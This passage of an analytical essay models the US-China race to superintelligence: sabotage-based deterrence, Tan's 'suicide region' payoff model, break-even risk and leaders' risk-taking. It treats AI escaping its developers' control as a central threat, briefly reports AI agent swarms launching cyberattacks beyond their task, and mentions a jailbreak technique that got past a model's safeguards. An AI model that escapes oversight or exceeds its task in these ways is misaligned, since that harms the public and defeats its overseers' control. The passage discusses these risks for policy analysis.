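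Lack of foresight is as much of a problem for deterrence based on fear of losing control. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction will fear neither its rival's machine nor its own. If anything, fear of dominance comes more easily, because governments have worried about rivals with better weapons for centuries and don't need to believe that a machine could escape its makers to worry about a rival's superintelligence.

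### Could anyone get far enough ahead?

Wildeford and Delaney also question whether either state would become dominant at all. In April 2025, they put China only about six months behind the United States. They thought China could probably steal an American model, and that nuclear forces might still be able to retaliate against a state with much better AI.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the leader in AI might never dominate its rivals. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, whereas people who expect dominance tend to assume that some level gives its owner power over everyone at the level below. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, such as drones, and factories may take a long time to produce better designs.

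The reply to both pairs of critics is that a small gap in time can be a large gap in capability. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on AI systems doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, a rival six months behind would be missing five years of ordinary progress. A commenter who defended the proposal under Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepted that states would have less reason for sabotage if they were confident the gap would stay small.

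Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also respond to this, arguing that dominance requires someone to stay in control of the leading systems, which an intelligence recursion makes less likely. Their response weakens the fear of dominance but not the "either way" argument, because the probability of a shared catastrophe rises by as much as the probability of a rival's victory falls.

Gradual progress is more damaging to the argument. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and to reach some fields years before others, so that nobody gains absolute power at a single moment. If such slow progress also gave engineers time to keep control, a rival's project would not threaten anyone's survival, either through dominance or through loss of control. He therefore wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States keeps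 investing to keep up and prepares its society for accidents and misuse. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also does not try to restrict the pace of AI progress. Two of the three RAND critics of 2025 thus went on to propose strategies that accept the race. If they are right about the danger, war is less likely, but fear of a rival's dominance will not slow anyone down.

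Doubts about dominance also reduce the temptation to race, though perhaps not by enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute these payoffs to advocates of racing: a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff for a joint race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because dominance is uncertain. A state then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Even the slightest doubt that the rival will hold back would therefore lead it to race. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes, and rely on deterrence and the further benefits of cooperation to make restraint the better choice.

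### A standoff between would-be winners

Suppose the critics are wrong on all these points, and neither government builds superintelligence because each expects the other to sabotage the attempt. If they fear only each other's dominance, both would still like to win, and each has a reason to look for a way round the other's sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might try this by hardening its data centres, hiding its progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but point out that it keeps a decisive American victory possible.

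A state that wanted to break out would probably find it easier over time. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers train frontier systems without the huge data centres that are easiest to attack, so threats of sabotage can slow AI development but probably cannot halt it for good. Each state would also want AI systems that helped it prevail over a powerful adversary, which could encourage the kind of power-seeking that makes loss of control more likely.

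Hendrycks and Khoja think the standoff would give both sides a reason to accept inspections, and that wary rivals are unlikely to agree to a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. This is the best argument for relying on fear of dominance. Two governments with very little trust in each other and no fear of their own AI systems might still negotiate, because each could wreck what the other was building. It is less clear whether they would keep the agreement once one of them thought it could finish its system in secret.

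That is where fear of losing control makes a difference, because it lowers the value of finishing. In the thin-ice example, with C at 5, finishing was worth s − 5(1 − s). Suppose again that sabotage costs a builder 0.25 more than stopping would, and that its rival will hold back if it does. The likelihood of sabotage needed to deter the builder depends heavily on s:

| Builder's s | Value of finishing | Chance of sabotage needed to deter it |
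|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | more than 80% |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | more than 74% |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | more than 62% |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | more than 29% |
| 0.80 | −0.20 | none |

A government that is sure its engineers can control the AI will stop building it only if sabotage is very likely. A government that sees an 85 percent chance of keeping control will stop even if it thinks sabotage would probably fail. It also has little to gain from building in secret, because a hidden AI can escape its control as easily as one built openly.

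## The case that a shared catastrophe restrains nobody

The sabotage example assumed the rival would hold back if the builder did. If the rival would carry on, a builder that stopped would give up its chance of winning and still face a catastrophe, so its fear of losing control would no longer be a reason to stop.

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, December 2025, revised May 2026) turns this objection into a formal model. Tan, a finance scholar, starts from a puzzle in his own field. Under real options theory, a firm can invest now or wait, and great uncertainty usually favours waiting. Yet the United States and China are investing in AI ever faster while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe.

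### Leading and following

Tan imagines two evenly matched states racing to deploy what he calls AGI, though he gives it the powers of a superintelligence. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower. A superintelligence that stays under control is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Deploying it costs the leader I. As before, s is the chance that it stays under control, and C is what each state loses if it does not. But C is now in the same units as V and I, not a multiple of the value of winning safely.

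The two states' expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)sV − (1 − s)C − I

Follower: SsV − (1 − s)C

The expected harm from a catastrophe, (1 − s)C, is the same in both lines, because an uncontrolled superintelligence hurts the follower as much as the state that deployed it. A state choosing between leading and following cares about the difference between the lines:

(1 − 2S)sV − I

C has dropped out, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. As long as S is below one half, leading is better than following whenever V is above the "preemption threshold":

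V = I / ((1 − 2S)s)

A government could also ask whether deploying is better than a world with no superintelligence, which is worth 0 to it. The leader's payoff must then be positive, so V has to be above the "survival threshold":

V = (I + (1 − s)C) / ((1 − S)s)

C matters here because a world with no superintelligence has no such catastrophe.

### The suicide region

Suppose the follower gets nothing, deploying costs 5, s is 0.5 and C is 1,000. The preemption threshold is 5/0.5 = 10, and the survival threshold is (5 + 500)/0.5 = 1,010. Tan calls the range between them the suicide region, because a state there deploys even though it expects a loss. If V is 100, the leader expects 50 − 500 − 5 = −455 and the follower expects −500, so leading is better than following by 45.

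If C rises to 10,000, the preemption threshold stays at 10 and the survival threshold rises to 10,010. The leader now expects −4,955 and the follower −5,000, so the difference is still 45. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region. States still deploy above 10, so the added danger makes them no keener to deploy, but they now expect a loss over a wider range. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

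The region exists whenever the preemption threshold is below the survival threshold:

I / ((1 − 2S)s) < (I + (1 − s)C) / ((1 − S)s)

Multiplying both sides by s(1 − S)(1 − 2S) gives:

(1 − S)I < (1 − 2S)I + (1 − 2S)(1 − s)C

Subtracting (1 − 2S)I from both sides leaves SI < (1 − 2S)(1 − s)C, so the condition is:

C > I·S / ((1 − 2S)(1 − s))

Tan prints a different condition under his second proposition. It cannot follow from the inequality he is rearranging, because it contains V and the inequality does not. When S is 0, his printed formula tests whether deploying at a particular V would bring a loss. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives the correct condition from Tan's two thresholds.

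The slip does not weaken Tan's argument. If the follower gets nothing, the region exists for any C above zero, unless control is certain. If the follower gets a fifth of the prize and the other numbers stay the same, C only has to exceed about 3.3.

### Sharing the prize or charging the leader

Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs. One is a windfall clause, an agreement to share the gains from a controlled superintelligence. With an equal split, nobody gains by going first. But in the example with C at 1,000, the region disappears only once the follower's share reaches about 49.75 per cent. The winner would also have to keep its promise after gaining the power to ignore it. Patell and Guest raise the same difficulty about American assurances.

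The other is a cost that only the leader bears, such as a deposit it forfeits if it deploys an unsafe system. This cost does not cancel, because the follower does not pay it. In Tan's formula, a deposit of 100 raises the preemption threshold from 10 to 110. The deposit would have to be 2C, or 2,000, to make a state as cautious as someone who counted both countries' losses. Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but thinks smaller deposits would still help.

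Kapelko objects that such remedies need an authority able to coerce the racers, and the world has none. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that arranges joint projects between AI developers, charges them a fee and spends it on alignment research. If this research raises s, the survival threshold falls towards the preemption threshold. But if the follower gets a fifth of the prize and C is 1,000, the region closes only when s is above about 99.8 per cent. Kapelko acknowledges that the research would also have to improve control without speeding up the race.

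### The contrast with nuclear deterrence

Tan uses the same method to explain why mutual assured destruction does not carry over to AI. For a nuclear first strike, let s be the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, and C the cost of retaliation. A state that does not strike survives, so Tan gives waiting a value of 0. Striking is worthwhile only if V is above:

V = (I + (1 − s)C) / s

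With the earlier numbers, this threshold is 1,010, and it rises as nuclear war becomes more destructive. If the enemy can almost certainly retaliate (s = 0.1), the threshold rises to 9,050. A state that holds back in the AI race gets no such safety, because its rival may deploy a system that escapes control. If the rival keeps control, it becomes dominant and the other state cannot retaliate. According to the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, an Australian think tank's plain-language account of the argument, states consider certain defeat worse than a high risk of catastrophe.

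That goes further than the model, in which a defeated follower loses only the prize. If the winner's dominance also inflicted harm worth 10 on the follower, the preemption threshold would fall from 10 to 0. A state would then deploy even a worthless superintelligence to stop its rival from deploying one.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes, in order to rebut it, Hunter Ash's argument about how superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as safety advocates believe, building it is the same act as "firing" it. A state that has not built a superintelligence has none to retaliate with.

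But Tan's nuclear threshold is the same formula as his survival threshold when the follower gets nothing. The two cases differ because he assumes that the nuclear rival does not strike and that the AI rival deploys. Nuclear restraint also depends on what each side expects of the other. In the essay's illustration, a country gets 0 if neither side strikes and −2 if it strikes alone, so it refrains if it expects the other side to refrain. If it expects an attack, it does better to strike (−4) than to refrain (−5), because striking may destroy some of the enemy's missiles.

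Tan could reply that the threat of retaliation gives each nuclear power good reason to expect the other to wait. He and his opponents disagree about whether anything gives rivals in the AI race the same confidence.

### Would the rival deploy anyway?

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying if the state waits. Let r be the probability that it does, and suppose again that the follower gets nothing. If neither side ever deploys, both get 0. Waiting is then worth −r(1 − s)C, and deploying is better only if V is above:

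V = (I + (1 − r)(1 − s)C) / s

When r is 1, this is Tan's preemption threshold. When r is 0, it is his survival threshold. With I at 5 and s at 0.5, the threshold changes quickly between them:

| Chance that the rival deploys if this state waits | Threshold when C is 1,000 | Threshold when C is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 20 | 110 |
| 90% | 110 | 1,010 |
| 50% | 510 | 5,010 |
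| 0% | 1,010 | 10,010 |

So C is irrelevant only if a state is certain that its rival will deploy. If V is 100 and C is 1,000, a state should wait if it thinks there is more than a 9 per cent chance that its rival will wait too. If C is 10,000, a chance above 0.9 per cent is enough. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

Waiting can be the better choice even if it only delays the rival. Tan assumes that control, s, improves with the time τ spent on safety research, so that s = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.1 a year, s reaches about 0.5 after seven years. Another year raises it to about 0.548, which cuts the follower's expected loss from 500 to about 452 when C is 1,000. If V is 100, deploying now has an expected value of −455, so a state would do slightly better to wait, even if its rival were certain to deploy a year later. In Tan's race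 nobody gets that extra year, because the rival deploys as soon as the state holds back.

### If sabotage could stop the leader

Tan's follower can only wait for the leader to succeed or fail. Under MAIM, the follower would try to sabotage the leader's project before the leader deployed anything.

Suppose sabotage works 80 per cent of the time and lowers the saboteur's payoff by 50, mostly through the risk of war. If C is 1,000, a state that sabotages its rival has an expected payoff of 0.2 × −500 − 50 = −150, compared with −500 for following and −455 for deploying first. Deploying first becomes the best choice only if V is above 710, or above 7,910 if C is 10,000. So C matters again, because the state can now make the catastrophe less likely.

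Sabotage has to be reasonably effective for this to work. If a state loses 50 by attempting sabotage and succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, it does no better than by waiting. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and missile strikes on a nuclear power could lead to losses far greater than 50.

### A race under way and a race not yet begun

Tan treats the race as already under way, citing evidence that includes a planned $100 billion American supercomputer, China's state-backed data centres and American controls on AI technology exports to China. If the rival is about to deploy and nobody can stop it, r is close to 1 and a state gains very little protection from its own restraint.

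The models that favour restraint begin earlier, when both states can still choose to hold back. Abraham and colleagues find the same cancellation as Tan if the rival has already accelerated, but not if it has held back. The LessWrong essay includes a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues go further by letting a state that pauses still win, so its pause makes a catastrophe less likely even if its rival races, whereas a follower in Tan's model has already lost. The models can therefore support opposite policies even with the same C.

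*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches Tan's conclusion with a different argument. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a "rivalry coefficient". If that coefficient is 1 and both countries have a capability of 10, one that slows down for safety and ends up at 8 loses 2 points of security, whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore cut safety work to the minimum. But this measure of security leaves out catastrophe, so the result applies to governments that ignore the danger and doesn't show that a government that feared losing control would race anyway.

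Tan accepts that a state may become cautious if reliable monitoring shows that its rival cannot deploy for a long time, because it can then go by the survival threshold. He expects the opposite near the end of the race, when monitoring might show a state that its rival is about to win and prompt it to deploy an unsafe system first. On this account, states could show restraint for years and then rush to deploy. An agreement would have to keep both states well short of deployment, or also have them share the prize.

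### Evidence that would favour each view

The spending that Tan cites does not show that either government is in the suicide region. A government that puts s at 0.95 and C at only 10 has a survival threshold of about 5.8, so if V is 100 it expects a large gain from deploying. It may race because it sees little danger, and from outside it would look the same as a government racing in despair. Data centres also have ordinary commercial uses. Rendall and colleagues do not think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, r is well below 1.

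Better evidence would come from a government that grew more afraid of losing control without changing its opinion of its rival. If it continued at the same speed, that would support Tan, since his preemption threshold does not depend on C. If it slowed down, it presumably thought its restraint could still affect the outcome.

The rival's response to a real pause would be even stronger evidence. Tan's case would be stronger if the rival kept going or moved its work to a secret site, and weaker if it also slowed down and let inspectors confirm it. The case also depends on how early each side could detect the other's preparations, and whether sabotage could delay a large project for months. If a state could see a deployment coming but couldn't delay it, it might use the warning only to decide when to rush its own project.

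## The view that a lead is worth the risk

The two states Tan describes race in despair, because both would prefer a world without superintelligence. People who want the United States to stay ahead of China are usually more hopeful. They think that American companies can probably keep control of what they build and that a Chinese victory would be terrible, so they accept some danger to prevent one.

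### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival was therefore at stake. He wanted a healthy lead partly for safety, because a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could stop to repair a dangerous system and work on alignment and still finish first.

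Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reasons similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), although he mainly calls for slowing down. He was alarmed that AI systems were speeding up the development of their own successors, and that a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks unrelated to their task in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

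He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and a slower pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not want a halt, but he thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

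*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. By this reasoning, if Chinese projects are six months behind, American companies can give up at most six months.

The plan therefore needs a long lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published four months before the essay, put the American lead at several months or more. It argued that tighter chip export controls and measures to stop Chinese companies copying American models might lengthen the lead to between 12 and 24 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times China's computing power, which gives it a lead of one to two years. On those figures, American companies could delay for about as long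 as Amodei wants without losing the lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to giving up any of the lead.

### What the argument assumes

The case for keeping ahead combines three claims, and each could be true without the others:

- A state that takes enough care can keep control of its superintelligence.
- Its rival would take less care.
- Subordination to the rival would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

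In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the danger of building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He expects the risks to be very small if developers make the right choices.

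Care helps, but how much it would help with a superintelligence is unknown, and events in 2026 were not encouraging. Amodei himself reports that less severe incidents like the one at OpenAI had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Shultz calls it "patently untrue" that American companies are carefully preventing alignment failures, and notes that OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, finds that research on deceptive AI has weakened his optimism about safety.

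Anthropic offers some figures to support the claim that China would be less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are evidence of weaker safeguards, but mostly of weaker safeguards against misuse. A model that helps a criminal is obeying its user, so the test is little evidence of whether the model would escape its developers' control.

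Chinese attitudes may also be changing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Beijing dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering. However, Singer suggests in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that this response reflects geopolitics more than a permanent position, and could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

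It is also unclear whether a long American lead would make the race safer. Anthropic argues that it would, because a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts this in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, citing a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams keep their progress private. In that model, adding teams increases the danger when capability is low but reduces it when capability is high. Ding adds that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants.

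That leaves the claim about subordination. Past dictatorships needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people could refuse. Anthropic fears that AI will do this work, which would make repression easier and much harder to resist. It also expects new AI capabilities to reach armed forces within weeks.

Ding doubts that AI will transform armed forces quickly. He found that electricity took decades to do so, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and he notes that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. A reader commented on his article that Ding does not take seriously the possibility of AI improving massively in a short time. If AI does improve that fast, electricity may be a poor guide to how soon it will affect military power.

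Anthropic weakens its own case by warning that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. If the contest goes on indefinitely, a country that falls behind can catch up, and falling behind is much less bad than losing control of a superintelligence. Accepting a high risk to stay ahead makes sense only if defeat would be nearly permanent.

Some Chinese engineers reason the same way about America. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to take over his speciality within about a year. The post is about his career rather than human extinction. Liu keeps working because other companies would build the models anyway, and because he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

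### Does Amodei contradict his own warning?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, where Amodei says that AI systems in general may escape human control but treats them as obedient weapons in a government's hands when he writes about China. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

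Amodei has a good reply to part of this. He predicts that Chinese projects will run the alignment risks, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they will be able to dominate democracies militarily. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he is considering two possible outcomes, and it is consistent to fear both. He can also say that the chance of losing control differs between builders, because it depends on how carefully they build.

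The rule that limits the slowdown ties American speed to China's position, but the time alignment takes depends on how hard the problem is. If alignment needs another 18 months and the lead is only six, American companies would slow down for six months and then speed up again with the problem unsolved. They would then be running the same risks for which Amodei criticises Chinese projects.

In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and in the same sentence that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first. These commitments conflict if building AI safely takes longer than the lead allows. Even if Anthropic stopped, its competitors and its government might continue.

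Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the question of Amodei's motive. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A company in that position gains from rules that keep its competitors behind, though it also has the most sales to lose from a slowdown. These incentives are a reason to have somebody else set the pace, as Karpf recommends, but they have no bearing on whether China would be less careful.

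### The break-even risk

A simple calculation shows how much danger a state should accept to avoid subordination. Suppose it has only two options, racing and yielding. If it yields, its rival wins and keeps control, and subordination is worth −L. Let p be the risk of losing control that the state believes it runs by racing, so that p = 1 − s. With a safe win worth 1 and loss of control worth −C, as in the thin-ice example, racing is worth:

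(1 − p) − pC

This is better than yielding if:

1 − p(1 + C) > −L

Rearranging gives the break-even risk:

p < (1 + L) / (1 + C)

In the earlier models with W, a safe loser got nothing at worst, which corresponds to an L of 0. A positive L means that losing is worse than if nobody had built superintelligence.

| Harm from subordination (L) | Break-even risk when C is 10 | Break-even risk when C is 100 |
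|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 100% | 11% |

If losing control is ten times as bad as winning is good (C = 10), a state that would neither gain nor lose from a rival's victory should yield when it puts the risk of losing control above about 9 per cent. If subordination to the rival is twice as bad as winning is good, the state should race at any risk up to about 27 per cent. If subordination is as bad as losing control, it should race at any risk below 100 per cent.

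Two people can therefore agree on racing for different reasons. Someone who expects careful engineers to keep the risk at half a per cent should race on every row of the table, even if they don't much fear China. Someone who thinks Chinese rule would be as bad as extinction should race even with no confidence in the engineers. A breakthrough or a failure in alignment might change the first person's mind but not the second's.

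The formula treats yielding as otherwise safe, so it understates the break-even risk for a state that thinks its rival might lose control too. It also leaves out joint restraint, which makes a much bigger difference. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, argues that Washington and Beijing should make AI safety a shared priority instead of racing for dominance. If both hold back, L drops out of the formula, as it does in the LessWrong essay's threshold for a joint pause. With C at 10, the break-even risk is then 9 per cent in every row.

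In practice a state will be unsure. If it thinks there is a chance h that its rival will also hold back, it should race only if:

p < (1 + (1 − h)L) / (1 + C)

When L and C are both 10, the break-even risk falls from 100 per cent to 55 per cent if h is one half, and to 18 per cent if h is 0.9. So even a state that fears subordination as much as extinction has reason to hold back if it trusts its rival enough.

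### "Better dead than Red"

During the Cold War, some Western anti-communists used the slogan "Better dead than Red". Taken literally, the slogan sets L equal to C. Amodei does not go that far, since he says his company would stop if safe AI proved impossible. Aschenbrenner comes closer when he describes the race as a matter of survival.

People sometimes hold such a view when the danger is real. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Fidel Castro wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev urging a nuclear strike on the United States if American troops invaded Cuba. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary at the time, later recalled Castro telling him that such a war would have destroyed Cuba completely.

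There are good reasons to put L well below C. Eastern Europeans lived under communist rule for four decades and then ended it, which they could not have done after a nuclear war. If Anthropic is right to fear automated repression, the next dictatorship might last longer, but even a very long one leaves some chance of recovery. A government that counts the lives of future generations may also put C nearer 100 than 10. It should then refuse a risk above 11 per cent even if L is 10.

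A person who says "better dead than Red" may be speaking only for themselves, but a government that acts on it makes that choice for its citizens and for every other country. Many Brazilians and Indonesians might regard Chinese dominance as little worse than American dominance, but they would die in the same catastrophe as Americans.

L also depends on what people say about AI. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that *Situational Awareness* helps create the dangerous world it describes, because treating AI as a matter of national survival encourages governments to take extraordinary measures against each other. In the formula, when one side talks about AI in terms of survival, L rises for the other side, which will then accept more risk.

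### States that want dominance

So far the state has raced mainly to avoid being dominated. Charles Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), distinguishes security seekers, which want enough power to protect what they have, from what he calls greedy states, which want more territory, wealth or influence even when nobody threatens them.

The difference matters most when the rival offers to hold back. A pure security seeker then gains nothing by racing, so it should accept the offer even if it sees little risk. A state that wants dominance can still gain by racing, and if it values winning at G instead of 1, it should reject joint restraint whenever p is below G/(G + C). With C at 10, it races at any risk up to 9 per cent if G is 1, up to 50 per cent if G is 10, and up to 80 per cent if G is 40.

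A state that seeks dominance can still fear losing control, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would take away that dominance along with everything else. But the fear has to be much stronger to restrain it, and trusting its rival to stop does not help. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, joint restraint is worth 10 and racing alone is worth 2. A dominance-seeking state that valued racing alone at 12 would race when it was sure that its rival had stopped.

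Andrew Kydd calls a state untrustworthy if it would exploit its rival's cooperation in this way. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he concludes that the mistrust of the early Cold War was mostly justified because the Soviet Union was expansionist. Historians still disagree about Soviet aims, even though many of the archives are open. A frightened state and a greedy one both arm themselves, so a rival finds it hard to tell them apart.

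Anthropic describes the "commanding lead" it wants for democracies as protection against authoritarian rule, but Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead might make China think it is running out of time to act. According to a 2025 FP Analytics report that Bauschard cites, if China's leaders believed that American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became lasting.

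### Leaders who accept long odds

The break-even formula assumes that a leader weighs each outcome by its probability and cares about the country as a whole. Research on risk-taking gives three reasons to expect that some leaders will not.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and often gamble to avoid a sure loss. In one experiment, participants chose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble has the larger expected loss, 3,200, yet 92 per cent of participants chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80 per cent took the certain 3,000. A president who thinks a rival is about to win may see yielding as a sure loss and racing as the only way to avoid it.

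Rose McDermott applied the theory to real decisions in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998). She argued that Jimmy Carter approved the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 because he saw himself as already losing. Such case studies are limited because the researcher has to work out the leader's reference point afterwards. The laboratory experiments used hypothetical sums of money, a much smaller stake than human extinction. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people give too much weight to very small probabilities, which is why they buy insurance. A leader told of a 1 per cent chance of extinction might therefore be more cautious than the formula recommends.

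Political scientists use "gambling for resurrection" for leaders who expect to lose power unless something dramatic saves them. For a leader who faces prison or execution after a modest defeat, a total defeat is hardly worse. That leader's personal L is close to C even if the country's is not. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans explains Germany's conduct in the First World War this way. Its rulers expected a disappointing peace to cause a revolution, so they fought on and in 1917 resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, although this was likely to bring the United States into the war.

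The wider evidence is mixed. In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders in greater danger of losing office were less likely to start international crises. A leader facing a superintelligence also has less reason to gamble, because leaders who lose a war may be able to go into exile, but nobody could flee an AI that had escaped control everywhere.

The third reason is personal rule. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks found that dictatorships dominated by one person started more military disputes than civilian dictatorships in which a party elite could punish the leader. The civilian dictatorships with such an elite were about as peaceful as democracies. A ruler whose subordinates owe their positions to him hears fewer warnings and faces less punishment for mistakes.

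Her evidence concerns ordinary military disputes, and it may partly reflect the kind of person who seizes sole power. Stalin, Mao and the Kims of North Korea all had nuclear weapons and none used them in war, which suggests that even such rulers can recognise what would destroy them. But the danger of nuclear weapons is obvious, whereas advisers would have to explain the danger AI poses to a ruler, and under personal rule they have reason to keep quiet.

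### What can still deter such a state

A state that seeks dominance or dreads subordination may keep racing even if it has a substantial fear of losing control. Sabotage by a rival could still deter it, because sabotage threatens the victory it is taking that risk to win.

How credible the threat of sabotage must be depends on what the state's rival will do if the state stops. Take a state that puts both L and C at 10 and p at 5 per cent. Its payoff from finishing its project is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, compared with 0 for joint restraint. Suppose its payoff from being sabotaged is 1 lower than its payoff from stopping. If its rival will also hold back, the threat deters the state once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 31 per cent. If its rival will carry on and dominate it, the payoff from stopping is −10, and the chance of successful sabotage must exceed 91 per cent.

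A threat therefore works far better when the state making it also credibly promises to hold back too. Thomas Schelling observed in the 1960s that deterrence in general depends on such a promise, since "stop or I shoot" works only if the person who stops expects not to be shot. The promise does little to deter a state that wants dominance for its own sake. If that state values winning at 10, finishing is worth 9, and sabotage must be more than 90 per cent likely to deter it, even when its rival has stopped.

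No threat will stop a leader who accepts any risk. Such a leader can be stopped only by losing the means to build advanced AI. Castro was stopped in a similar way when Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet Union's missiles from Cuba, even though nobody had persuaded Castro that a nuclear war would be too terrible.

Building superintelligence mainly requires chips, data centres, electricity and skilled people. Sabotage that destroys a data centre and export controls that keep chips out both work whatever the leader believes. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Ding warns that the controls may also speed up China's efforts to make its own advanced chips, which would matter more if superintelligence took ten years than if it took two.

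Taking away the means is also dangerous. Sabotage risks war, and gradually restricting the supply of chips gives a leader time to respond. Prospect theory suggests that a leader whose position is steadily worsening will be more willing to gamble, perhaps by attacking Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, or by deploying a system that the engineers say is not ready.

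## What Washington and Beijing say and do about losing control

The models of the race depend on how likely each government thinks it is to keep control of a superintelligence, and how bad it thinks failure would be. Governments do not publish such estimates, so outsiders have to infer them from speeches, official articles, regulations and export licences. Many people skip this step. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in America, that the United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China slows down too, and China won't. People who defend American policy to him with this argument often first admit that they are not experts on China.

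In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) also assumed that Beijing was not yet afraid. He wrote on 14 September that somebody still had to make China "properly scared". Two months later, a leading Communist Party journal warned that AI might threaten human survival.

### Trump's change of tone

Smith wrote just after Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew 170 million views. On the day Smith's essay appeared, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

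Trump soon sounded different. On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The next day he announced that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to "joint guardrails". He has also said that superintelligence "may be too super", a remark quoted in the full title of *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post that reviews both governments' statements.
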